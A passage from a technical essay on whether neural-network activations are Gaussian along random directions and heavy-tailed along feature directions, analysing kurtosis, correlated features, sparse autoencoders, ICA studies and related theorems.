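Even very weak correlations can matter because there are so many pairs of features. If r is the average correlation between the on-off patterns of two features, Var(N) is about K(1 + (n − 1)r). With 24,576 features, an average correlation of 0.001 makes this variance about 26 times as large and raises κ from 0.18 to 1.7.

Correlations that average out to zero can still increase Var(N). *SynthSAEBench* draws a normally distributed number for each feature, with correlations between the numbers, and switches the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. In the standard configuration, these correlations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Suppose the 24,576 features in our example had such correlations. A correlation of +0.05 would make two features fire together 1.6 times as often as independent ones, and −0.05 would make them do so 0.6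 times as often. The increases outweigh the decreases, so Var(N) would be about six times as large and κ would be about 0.5.

### Uncorrelated features with a shared scale

Features can be uncorrelated and still give heavy tails in every direction. Suppose each token has an intensity T that multiplies all its feature values, so that s_i = T z_i, where the z_i are independent with mean zero and don't depend on T. For two different features, the average of s_i s_j is the average of T² times the averages of z_i and z_j, which is zero. The features are therefore uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated because a large T tends to make them all large at once.

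With many active features, u·x is T times a nearly Gaussian variable, and

κ ≈ 3 Var(T²) / (E T²)²

If T is 1 on half of the tokens and 2 on the other half, κ is 1.08, however many features there are. In Dümbgen and Zerial's terms, the histogram approaches a scale mixture whose variances are distributed like T². Dividing each activation vector by its length, as Liu and Han do, removes T.

The activation vectors in SynthSAEBench have an average length of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, set to match a layer of the language model Pythia-160M. If the mean of the vectors is small compared with their typical length, this variation in length implies an excess kurtosis of about 0.37 along random directions. An average of 34 features are active at once, and if they fired independently with constant strength, the excess kurtosis would be 3/34, or about 0.09. Part of the difference probably arises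 because related features vary in strength together. The benchmark arranges many features in families, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", and multiplies a child's strength by its parent's relative strength.

Pairwise independence is stronger than zero correlation, but it still doesn't guarantee that the central limit theorem holds. *A counterexample to the central limit theorem for pairwise independent random variables* (Avanzi, Boglioni Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) builds on a simple example. A die is rolled many times, and each pair of rolls gets a variable equal to 1 if the two rolls match and 0 otherwise. Any two of these variables are independent, but three need not be: if rolls 1 and 2 match, and rolls 2 and 3 match, then rolls 1 and 3 must match. The total number of matches can be far above its average but not equally far below, so it stays skewed however many rolls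 there are. With a 100-sided die, each variable has a 1% chance of being 1, and the excess kurtosis of the total approaches 0.12 instead of zero. In *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem*, Raič (2025) proved that even independence among every three variables is not enough, whatever distribution they share, as long as it has finite variance and isn't concentrated at a single value.

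These counterexamples add the variables with equal weights, which amounts to choosing one particular direction. Dependence among three or more pairwise independent features can make particular directions non-Gaussian, possibly including a feature's own, but it leaves almost all random directions Gaussian. This is because, when feature directions are perpendicular, the variance of |x|² depends only on pairs of features, so pairwise independent features give the same variation in length as fully independent ones. The activation vectors still have similar lengths and are still nearly perpendicular to one another, as Diaconis and Freedman require.

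### Mutually exclusive features

Some features rarely occur together, such as those for different days of the week. Suppose at most one feature in each group can be active, and let q be the probability that a group has an active feature. If the groups are independent, the variance of N falls from K to K(1 − q), and

κ = (9 − 3q)/K

If q = 1, every group always has exactly one active feature, so the number of active features is constant and only the 6/K term from varying strengths remains. At K = 50, this reduces the total from 0.18 to 0.12.

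Mutual exclusion removes at most a third of the kurtosis when strengths are normal, whereas features firing together can multiply it many times. In the example, q = 1 would require 50 groups of about 490 features each. Seven mutually exclusive weekday features, each active on 0.2% of tokens, give a q of 0.014, and if all features came in such groups, κ would fall by less than 1%.

Feature hierarchies combine the two effects. In SynthSAEBench, a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude one another, so a tree has at most one active path, with up to four features on it. If every active path contained all four features, the trees would act like blocks of four, and κ would be 18/K, twice the value for independent features, despite the exclusion between siblings.

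### When companions point in similar directions

So far, the overlaps between features that fire together have been no larger than between any other features. Suppose instead that features belonging to one topic have an average overlap γ, and that each active feature has the value 1. Two tokens on the topic, each with K active features, have an inner product of about K²γ and squared lengths of about K + K(K − 1)γ. The cosine between their activation vectors is therefore about

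Kγ / (1 + (K − 1)γ)

With K = 50, an average overlap of 0.05 gives a cosine of 0.72, and even 0.01 gives 0.34, because the inner product adds up 2,500 overlaps with a positive average. Overlaps between random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a magnitude of 0.036, which is more than 0.01, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel when added.

This breaks Diaconis and Freedman's condition that nearly all pairs of activation vectors be close to perpendicular. If every token had the same topic, centring would remove the common part. But suppose half of the tokens are on one topic and half on another, with γ = 0.05 within each topic and no systematic overlap between topics. Centring then leaves two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, and the direction between them accounts for 57% of the total variance. About 38% of random directions have a histogram with two peaks. Along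 most random directions the excess kurtosis is negative, so features that occur together can also make tails lighter than a Gaussian's.

Meckes's bound on how much individual directions differ weakens too. If one direction keeps a fixed share of the total variance as dimensions are added, the bound no longer tightens.

### A feature's own direction among its companions

The block model also gives the kurtosis along a feature's own direction. The table uses 24,576 features in 768 dimensions with random feature directions and K = 50.

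| Features per block | κ, random direction | κ, feature direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

When features occur together, kurtosis rises along both the feature direction and random directions, but the contrast between them shrinks. The feature direction still stands out because kurtosis varies by less than 1% between random directions in the two block cases. But if ten features with perpendicular directions always fire together, with independent normal strengths, the data look the same along every direction in the ten-dimensional space they span. A search for high kurtosis can then find this space but not the ten feature directions within it.

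Active values that are always positive have a different effect. Because the overlap between w_1 and a companion's direction is fixed, a companion that fires whenever feature 1 does shifts the projection by a similar amount on every token where feature 1 is active. With nine such companions, all with value 1 and random overlaps, the total shift is typically about 0.11. The projection might always be near 1.11 instead of 1 for one feature, and near 0.89 for another. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove this shift, although it would remove independent interference.

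If all nine overlaps are 0.1, the reading rises to 1.9. If they are all −0.1, it falls to 0.1, and tokens where the feature is active become hard to distinguish from those where it is inactive. Positive overlaps therefore skew the histogram towards the feature's active side, while negative ones can remove its tail. Positive overlaps also make each block's combined vector longer, so the interference from other blocks rises from 0.26 to 0.35, but the signal-to-noise ratio still improves from 3.9 to 5.4.

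However, these ten features act as one large feature. The excess kurtosis is about 2.1 along each member's direction and about 28 along their average direction, so a search for directions with high kurtosis would find the average direction rather than any member's.

### Evidence from trained language models

Most evidence about which features occur together comes from sparse autoencoders. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined an autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then clustered the features by co-occurrence alone and tested whether the features' directions predicted the clusters. When they split the features into two clusters, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other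 mostly on English text.

The directions predicted the clusters. The clusters' agreement with a separate clustering based on directions was 954 standard deviations above chance, and a classifier trained on directions scored 74 standard deviations above one trained on random vectors. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. The block formula also assumes that features are active on the same token, and features that fire within 256 tokens of each other may not be.

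Li, Michaud and colleagues also found that the feature directions are spread unevenly over the space. The variances of these directions along their principal components fall roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12. If we calculate the effective number of dimensions from these variances, in the same way as the effective number of features, we get about 70 for the 100 largest components, so the imbalance is mild. The variances of the activations fell even more slowly.

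At a finer scale, features that fire together need not have similar directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a continuous shape in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, such as colours, temperatures and days of the week. They took the three best autoencoder features for each of these three concepts and tested which similarity measures could group the nine features by concept. Neither the overlap between directions nor the ordinary correlation between activations could. Two measures based on which features fire together worked best. One of them, a model from the physics of magnets, estimates a direct coupling between each pair of features after accounting for the others. The coupling is positive when two features tend to fire together and negative when they tend not to.

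Ordinary correlation is a poor way to detect rare features that exclude each other. Two features that are each active on 0.2% of tokens and never fire together have a correlation of only −0.002, because independent features would rarely fire together either. Nine features are a small test, but they show that the match between firing and direction in Gemma's large clusters need not hold for individual concepts.

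*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also describes feature families, in which child features fire with their parent but rarely with one another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports 814 clusters of features that fire together. Its method keeps the most strongly related 1% of feature pairs, however weak those relationships are, so the number of clusters doesn't indicate how strongly the features depend on one another.

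Autoencoders can also distort the dependence they are used to measure. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a small autoencoder on four known features with perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the autoencoder merged the parent's direction into the child's entry and stopped activating the parent's entry whenever the child fired. Someone who counted the autoencoder's activations would wrongly conclude that the two features exclude each other.

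In SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, stronger correlations between features made autoencoders slightly worse at detecting individual features, although most autoencoders reconstructed the activations better. The SynthSAEBench paper attributes this to autoencoders mixing correlated features.

### How networks arrange correlated features

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because their relationships matter. In its example, the features for a hand game share one subspace, those for a coin share another, and the two subspaces are perpendicular. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a looser separation in a trained autoencoder, where about 25% of the features lie mostly in a subspace with 25% of the dimensions and the other features lie mostly in the rest of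 the space. Both parts have the same number of features per dimension, so this division alone doesn't change the average interference.

The most detailed results come from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text with known features. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, with a value of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The autoencoder compressed these 10,000 values into a few hundred dimensions, then reconstructed each value by projecting the compressed vector onto that word's direction, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero.

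With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Keeping all words separate and filtering out the interference requires a direction of length close to 1 for each word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. A projection that uses the correlations between words needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions, so its penalty is smaller.

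Interference from other words can help the autoencoder reconstruct a word, as it does for "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed almost none of it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, and interference improved it in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". Large projections onto the "Beatles" direction therefore come mostly from words that occur with "Beatles". The same words also raise the projection when "Beatles" is absent, and the autoencoder relies on the bias and the cutoff at zero to prevent false positives.

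Correlations can also make features easier to read with a linear probe. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month names, although their directions overlapped. A projection that good would keep about 96% of a feature's excess kurtosis. In the example with 24,576 independent features, a feature accounted for only 3% of the variance along its own direction. Most words benefited less than the month names. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout to reach that level.

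Correlations also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models for each of several kinds of input and compared how the same features overlapped in different models. The overlap patterns had a correlation of about 0.17 between models when the inputs were uncorrelated, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

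It's less clear whether correlations explain all the structure in feature directions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that they don't, citing the days of the week, which lie in order on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers an explanation for a similar circle of months. January shares passages with December and February more often than with August, and these correlations are enough to produce the circle. But the researchers also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which arranged the numbers in circles even though no two were correlated in the data. They conclude that this network represents the sine and cosine of an angle as quantities to compute with, not as the presence or absence of a property.

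The cosine of a uniformly distributed angle has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so a direction that carries this cosine on every token has lighter tails than a Gaussian. If the cosine is present on only 1% of tokens and the value is zero on the rest, the excess kurtosis without interference is 147. The angle's sine and cosine trace a circle, and the excess kurtosis is the same along every direction in the circle's plane, so kurtosis can locate the plane but can't identify the sine and cosine axes within it.

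## Do the activations of trained networks fit the argument?

The most direct test so far, by Liu and Han, supports the argument. In three language models, activations look nearly Gaussian along random directions and have heavier tails along the directions that sparse autoencoders learned. However, Liu and Han first scaled every activation vector to the same length, which alone is enough to make most random directions look Gaussian. The difference between learned and random directions is better evidence, because both were measured on the same scaled vectors. Some layers of a protein model are a clear exception, because random directions there have heavy tails.

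### Random, learned and searched-for directions

Liu and Han recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer block adds its output, at a million token positions per layer in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these activations along 32,768 random directions, the directions of publicly available sparse autoencoders, and the directions that independent component analysis (ICA) found in the same layer. In all three models, the median excess kurtosis was close to zero for random directions, higher for autoencoder directions and highest for ICA directions.

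The ICA result mainly confirms that the search worked, since ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions and will find some that look non-Gaussian in any finite sample. Suppose the activations were exactly Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and u pointed along one token's whitened activation vector. That token's projection would be about √768, or 28 standard deviations, and its fourth power would add 768²/1,000,000, or about 0.6, to the excess kurtosis over a million tokens. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one token could add 5.3. The GPT-2 directions that Liu and Han use as examples have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, so a single token can't explain them. Their search also maximises a measure that grows much more slowly than the fourth power, so single tokens influence it less.

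The autoencoder directions are a fairer test because autoencoder training does not use kurtosis. Other groups trained these autoencoders on far more text, so the directions are unlikely to be overfitted to this sample.

The argument predicts that autoencoder directions will have heavier tails than random ones, but we can't predict how much heavier without knowing how many features there are. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and 50 active features, a feature adds about 1.35 to the excess kurtosis along its own direction if there are 24,576 features, but only about 0.04 if there are a million.

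The difference between ICA and autoencoder directions is harder to interpret because the two kinds of direction have different roles. The autoencoder directions are used to write features into the reconstruction, like w_i in the additive model. The ICA directions in this comparison are used to read a component's score, and ICA fits them to exclude the other components as far as possible. Projections onto a reading direction usually contain less interference, so they could have heavier tails even if both methods had found the same features. The autoencoder's encoder directions, which are also used for reading, would have been a closer match to the ICA directions.

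### What the ICA directions respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 ICA components at random from each model and had experts label them. For each component, the experts read the text around high-scoring tokens, proposed a label, and wrote prompts that should trigger the component and similar prompts that should not. They labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. Of the labelled components, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others tracked sentence structure, genre or the token's position.

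A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 of them supported and six partly supported. This expert knew the original labels, which may have influenced the judgements. All 150 directions came from ICA, so the audit doesn't show how many random directions the same annotators would have labelled.

One GPT-2 component is labeled "gaming language". Its scores were 21.5 and 16.4 standard deviations in two sentences of advice for video-game players, but 0.2 and −0.3 in two sentences with the same structure about a dinner and a work project. The component has an excess kurtosis of 31, so the fourth power of its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, averages 34. At most 34/20⁴ of the tokens, about one in 4,700, can therefore lie 20 or more standard deviations from the mean.

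Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. For each high-scoring token, they gave the model only that token, then the last two tokens, then the last three, up to 11. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the same sign as before. The component for "after" needs only one token, the word itself. The gaming component needs 3.2 on average, and a component that responds to repeated section headers (excess kurtosis 23) needs 7.7.

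Components with higher kurtosis tend to depend on less context. The rank correlation between kurtosis and the amount of context needed was moderate, between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. One possible reason is that, by the formula for a sparse feature, features that are active more often have lower kurtosis. A feature for a topic can stay active through a whole passage, while a feature for a single word is active only where the word occurs. Ranking directions by kurtosis will therefore tend to put word features ahead of topic features.

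Liu and Han suggest that this relationship explains an older finding, that autoencoder features with higher kurtosis score better when a language model tries to explain them. If a feature depends on one word, that word appears in every top example, but a short excerpt may not show the cause if the feature depends on something several sentences back.

Individual tokens usually have several strong components, as the additive model assumes. Liu and Han followed four uses of the word "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2. All four start with the same embedding. In later layers, the first use, in a sentence about going to a bank before a trip, has components for finance and organisations. The second, about sitting on a grassy bank, has components for water, places and body posture. The last use also refers to a riverbank, but its components are largely financial, because the words that reveal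 its meaning come after it and cannot affect its activations.

ICA components were also useful for classifying text. In a standard benchmark, a classifier uses only a few components to recognise a property such as the topic of a news article. ICA performed about as well as the public autoencoders and consistently better than principal component analysis, which chooses directions by their variance. This supports the idea that the shape of the distribution along a direction is more informative than its variance.

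The two methods often find directions that respond to the same thing but point different ways. The autoencoder direction closest to the "after" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with it, yet it was the most active autoencoder direction on the component's top-scoring token. Other ICA components have no counterpart. For one GPT-2 component, labelled "water, removed", the closest autoencoder direction has a cosine of 0.10. That is lower than the cosine of about 0.15 that a random direction would typically have with the nearest of tens of thousands of other random directions.

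### The effect of equal lengths

When all activation vectors have the same length, the excess kurtosis pooled over random directions is −6/(m + 2), or −0.008 for GPT-2 small, whatever the features are. So Liu and Han would probably have found near-Gaussian random directions even if the unscaled activations had very heavy tails.

That figure applies to a histogram that pools many directions, but the result still rules out two ways single directions could be far from Gaussian. A few strongly non-Gaussian directions could have held most of the variance, or the activation vectors could have formed a few large clusters. Either would have moved the values for many of the random directions away from zero.

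Simon and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the scaling mattered for GPT-2. They divided the length of the average activation vector by the typical variation around it, before and after normalising each token's vector. Unequal vector lengths add to the variation, so normalising raises this ratio. In the median layer, it rose by a factor of 2.5 in GPT-2, 4.3 in the language model ModernBERT-Large and 5.3 in the image model DINOv3-7B.

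We can turn the factor of 2.5 into a rough lower limit on kurtosis. We assume that a vector's length is unrelated to its direction, and that after normalising, the average vector is at most as long as the typical variation around it, which is true of the GPT-2 layer in Simon and colleagues' example. A factor of 2.5 then requires the average squared length to be at least 3.6 times the square of the average length, so the pooled excess kurtosis along random directions is at least about 5.

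GPT-2's unscaled activations would therefore fail a kurtosis test along random directions, although their histograms could still look like bell curves. A few extremely long vectors, such as those with massive activations, would be enough to produce the unequal lengths but would hardly change the centre of the histogram.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, because it reports that residual-stream vectors vary mainly in direction and much less in length. But it compares responses to structured sets of prompts, which vary less than a million tokens of ordinary text. The two findings are also compatible, because a few very long vectors can dominate the kurtosis even when nearly all the others have similar lengths.

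Scaling the vectors to equal length doesn't explain why the autoencoder directions differ from random ones. Both sets of projections come from the same vectors, so the scaling would push both towards a Gaussian if nothing distinguished the directions. The autoencoder directions must therefore be special in some way, though heavy tails alone don't show that each one corresponds to a feature.

### A protein model with heavy tails along random directions

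Simon and colleagues measured random projections because their formula for the share of autoencoder features that never activate assumes that these projections are Gaussian. A feature that starts with a constant offset of −6 standard deviations will almost never activate if the projections are Gaussian, but sometimes will if they are heavy-tailed.

Random projections are close to Gaussian in layer 8 of ESM3, a protein model, but in layer 29 they have an excess kurtosis of about 1.1 and much larger extremes. The largest of 100,000 projections on each direction in layer 29 had a median of 8.0 standard deviations across 5,000 random directions, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data. If the projections were Gaussian, the chance of even one value that large among 100,000 would be about 6 in 100 billion.

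The kurtosis of single coordinates had a correlation of 0.97 with the kurtosis of random projections. This would be surprising if the coordinates were independent, because mixing them would remove almost all of their excess kurtosis, as *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) also proves. Even with 384 coordinates, the number in the smallest model that Simon and colleagues studied, independent coordinates with an excess kurtosis of 1.1 would produce an excess kurtosis of less than 0.01 along a random direction.

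The coordinates in layer 29 must therefore tend to be large on the same tokens. This could happen if some tokens lie unusually far from the average vector in every direction. Suppose 1% of tokens are 2.7 times as far away as the rest, and the projections are otherwise Gaussian. The excess kurtosis is then about 1.0 and the largest of 100,000 projections is typically a little over 8 standard deviations, both close to the measured values. A few strong, heavy-tailed features that have components in most coordinates could have a similar effect.

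If the first explanation is right, ESM3 still fits Dümbgen and Zerial's theorem, which predicts a scale mixture of Gaussians when lengths vary. Scaling the vectors before centring them, as Liu and Han did, would probably not have removed these tails, because ESM3's average vector is so long. In layer 24, near layer 29, it is about eight times as long as the typical variation around it.

The kurtosis is high across roughly layers 17 to 31 of ESM3, not just at layer 29, and peaks at about 1.4. In another protein model, ESM2-650M, it is above 3 at the first two layers. Simon and colleagues suggest that those layers are still close to the embedding, which looks up one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A protein model's vocabulary consists mostly of the 20 standard amino acids, so its early activation vectors take fewer distinct values than the argument requires.

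These layers are exceptions. Simon and colleagues compared 454 layers from language, image, protein and genomic models, and most had an excess kurtosis below about 0.3. They scaled every token's vector to the same length before measuring the relative length of the average vector. If they also did this before measuring kurtosis, the low values are partly a result of the scaling, as in Liu and Han's test.

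### Pooling coordinates

Older evidence comes from histograms of all the numbers in a layer's activation vectors. Researchers plotted these for GPT-2 in early 2023 and described them as nearly Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers. Others objected that the tails looked exponential. In later work on GPT-2 and Pythia models, the logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has exponential tails, usually fitted best. The histograms also had small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one.

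These histograms don't test the argument about random directions, because each one pools hundreds of coordinates with different variances. Suppose every coordinate is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, and coordinate j has variance V_j. The pooled histogram is then a scale mixture, and its excess kurtosis is

κ = 3 Var(V_j) / (average of V_j)²

where the variance and the average are taken over coordinates. A logistic distribution has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. The pool reaches the same value if the standard deviation of the V_j is about 63% of their average, which is a moderate spread. So a good logistic fit to the pool doesn't mean that any single coordinate has logistic tails.

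Coordinates with different averages also change the pooled histogram. If one coordinate in GPT-2 small is always near a large positive value, it adds a separate peak containing 1/768, or about 0.13%, of the numbers, even though its own histogram might be a narrow bell curve. Many of the outliers and secondary peaks could come from such coordinates, which would also explain why GPT-2's outliers appear in the same coordinates across tokens.

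Plotting each coordinate separately would avoid the pooling problem, but coordinates aren't random directions either. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions, although nothing in the transformer's architecture gives them a special role. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate.

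Quantisation stores activations with fewer bits. A single very large number makes four-bit rounding inaccurate for the rest of the vector, so engineers often rotate the vectors first, which replaces the coordinates with other directions and spreads such outliers out. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the effect of rotation in five language models. The hidden activations inside the feed-forward blocks had an excess kurtosis between 222 and 1,138 before rotation and about zero after a full rotation.

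These figures describe the numbers within one token's vector, whereas the argument concerns many tokens along one direction. For a single vector, the rotation alone nearly guarantees the result, because it combines all d coordinates with equal weights and random signs. If the original numbers have mean zero and excess kurtosis k, the rotated ones have an average excess kurtosis of about −2(k + 3)/d. With the 9,728 coordinates of Qwen3-4B's hidden layer, values of k between 222 and 1,138 give results between −0.05 and −0.23, a range that includes the −0.10 Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured.

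The same layer illustrates the pooling problem. A widely used quantisation tool can't rotate all 9,728 coordinates at once, so a common workaround divides them into 19 blocks of 512 and rotates each block separately. After this, the coordinates still had an excess kurtosis of 5.9. The values within each block may well be close to Gaussian, but a block with an outlier keeps a larger variance than the others. By the pooling formula, an excess kurtosis of 5.9 corresponds to block variances whose standard deviation is about 1.4 times their mean.

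In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) also looked at individual inputs. In a GPT-2-type model, the coordinates of a residual-stream vector had an excess kurtosis of about −0.12, close to the Gaussian value of 0. The hidden units of the first block had an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79.

A hidden unit's value before the nonlinearity is the projection of the block's input onto that unit's weight vector, plus a constant. If the weight vectors were random and equal in length, the values across units would be approximately Gaussian for any input. The heavy tails therefore suggest that training aligned some units with particular inputs, which fits the argument about feature directions. Weight vectors of unequal length could also produce heavy tails, for the same reason that pooled coordinates do.

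Zhou and Bordelon explain the near-Gaussian residual stream differently. For very wide and deep networks that start from random Gaussian weights, their theory predicts that some training algorithms keep the residual stream's coordinates jointly Gaussian throughout training, because the updates don't favour any coordinate. Adam doesn't generally preserve this property. The derivation doesn't assume sparse features, which is another reason Gaussian-looking activations are weak evidence for superposition.

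### Image networks

Image networks appear at first to contradict the argument. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) examined three convolutional networks on four sets of images. Histograms of the first layers' activations still looked somewhat like a bell curve, which they attribute to the colours of the input images. From the third layer they examined onward, the histograms were almost entirely a long tail. A Gaussian fitted poorly after the first layer, while the Weibull distribution, which can have short or long tails, fitted well. They conclude that the activations are inconsistent with the central limit theorem.

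However, they measured the network's own units, not random directions. Convolutional networks apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, so the units are not arbitrary axes, and training can align them with features. The central limit theorem doesn't imply any particular distribution along such directions. A Gaussian is also a poor model for any quantity that can't be negative, whereas the Weibull distribution is defined only for non-negative values.

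The evidence that tails lengthen with depth is weaker than the evidence that Gaussians fit poorly. Chapman and Farvardin measure tail length by a Weibull parameter θ, which generally increases from layer to layer. But in their formula, the probability of exceeding x is exp(−(θx)^k), so θ only changes the scale of x, while the exponent k determines how heavy the tail is. A rise in θ could therefore just reflect smaller activations. The histograms do show longer tails in deeper layers, which supports the claim independently of θ.

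Chapman and Farvardin also found that pairs of units were nearly unrelated over their normal range but tended to reach extreme values together. They suggest that one meaningful part of an image may strongly activate several units at once. If this is common, the activation vectors vary in length more than they would if the units were independent, and random directions should have heavier tails, as in ESM3. Projecting the same activations onto random directions would test this.

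The networks also rely most on their large activations. Removing the highest values destroyed classification accuracy, while removing low values had little effect. Even capping the highest values did more damage than setting an equal number of randomly chosen values to zero. We would expect this if the units respond to sparse features, because the rare large values would then carry most of the information.

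## Does a heavy-tailed direction show that a feature is there?

If activation vectors are sums of many sparse, independent features, the directions with the heaviest tails align almost exactly with the feature directions, even when features outnumber dimensions. But real activations may not follow that model. Heavy tails can also come from activation vectors of unequal length, from patterns in the text that persist in the activations of an untrained network, or from searching many directions with too few tokens. Some features also don't produce heavy tails.

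### Maxima of the fourth moment

Suppose we start from a random direction u and keep turning it to increase the average fourth power of u·x until we reach a local maximum, where every small turn lowers the average. Does such a maximum always lie near a feature direction?

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, answered this for features that are normally distributed when active. They assume that the squares of the overlaps c_i = u·w_i add up to n/m for every u, so that the data have the same variance in every direction. In that case

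average of (u·x)⁴ = 3p(1 − p) × (c_1⁴ + … + c_n⁴) + 3p²(n/m)²

The last term is the same for every u, so the search increases only the sum of fourth powers. Since the sum of squares is fixed, the sum of fourth powers is large when one overlap is much larger than the rest, as it is at a feature direction.

Qu and colleagues proved that the search has no false maxima if there are at most about three features per dimension, the overlaps between features are small enough, and there are enough tokens. Wherever the slope is zero, either turning u in some direction still increases the fourth moment, or u has a cosine above 0.99 with a feature direction or its opposite. The condition on overlaps matters in the toy model, where the pentagon has only 2.5 features per dimension but overlaps as large as 0.81, and every direction in the plane has the same kurtosis.

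Taken literally, the theorem covers no real network. With its constants, two features per dimension require every overlap to be below about 0.000004, and that many directions can't be so close to perpendicular in fewer than about 30 billion dimensions. The number of tokens required grows as m⁶, which is 2 × 10¹⁷ for m = 768. In simulations, the search did far better than the theorem guarantees. With three features per dimension, it succeeded on 50,000 samples, even when each feature was active 30% of the time. With unlimited samples, it worked until n reached about m². Qu and colleagues suspect that there are no false maxima in that range, but they haven't proved it.

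In *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, Ge and Ma (2017) assumed random feature directions and got closer to the numbers of interest. Their theorem holds when m is large enough and n is between m^(1+ε) and m^(2−ε), for any small constant ε. A random direction has a sum of fourth powers of about 3n/m². Among directions whose sum exceeds this by some fixed percentage, however small, there are exactly 2n local maxima, one near each feature direction and one near its opposite. In 768 dimensions, m² is about 590,000, so the example with 24,576 features falls inside the range. By a rough calculation, each maximum in that example is about 0.03 from the true direction, a cosine of 0.9996.

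We don't yet know whether there are false maxima below that level. This matters for a search that starts at random, because with 24,576 features almost every random direction is within a few per cent of the average. Ge and Ma conjecture that a few steps are enough to climb above the level. The uncertainty has little effect in practice if we ignore any maximum that is no more heavy-tailed than a random direction.

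Their theorem also concerns the fourth moment, not the kurtosis, and the two differ when the variance depends on direction. With 24,576 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, the variance is about twice as large along the widest direction as along the narrowest, so one should whiten the data before searching for directions with high kurtosis.

Both theorems assume that the features exist and show where the maxima then are. Neither rules out other kinds of data with heavy-tailed maxima.

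### Heavy tails without a learned feature

A scale factor shared by all features makes every direction heavy-tailed, so no fixed kurtosis threshold can identify features.

A less obvious mistake is to measure kurtosis after a sparse autoencoder has applied its threshold instead of before. Each entry of the autoencoder, called a latent, usually outputs zero until the projection onto its direction exceeds a threshold. Even if the projection is exactly Gaussian, a threshold of three standard deviations makes the output nonzero on only 0.13% of tokens and gives it an excess kurtosis of about 3,600. Sparse outputs are therefore no evidence that the activations have heavy tails along the autoencoder's directions.

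It is also risky to rely on whether a person or a language model can describe what a direction responds to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of the autoencoders' directions at or near random values. In one version these were the directions that write features into the reconstruction, and in another they were the directions that read features from the activations. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues cite an older finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top-activating texts for a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron.

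#### Untrained networks

Regularities in the text can make a direction heavy-tailed even in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose every token in the vocabulary has a random embedding of length one in 768 dimensions. For a word that makes up one token in a thousand, the projection onto its own embedding is 1 at that word and typically about 0.036 in size elsewhere, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 190. A linear layer A preserves the sparse coefficients s_i, because it turns s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + … into s_1 Aw_1 + s_2 Aw_2 + …, which has the same coefficients on new directions.

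In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

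The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the random networks had scored well because each token kept the same embedding throughout.

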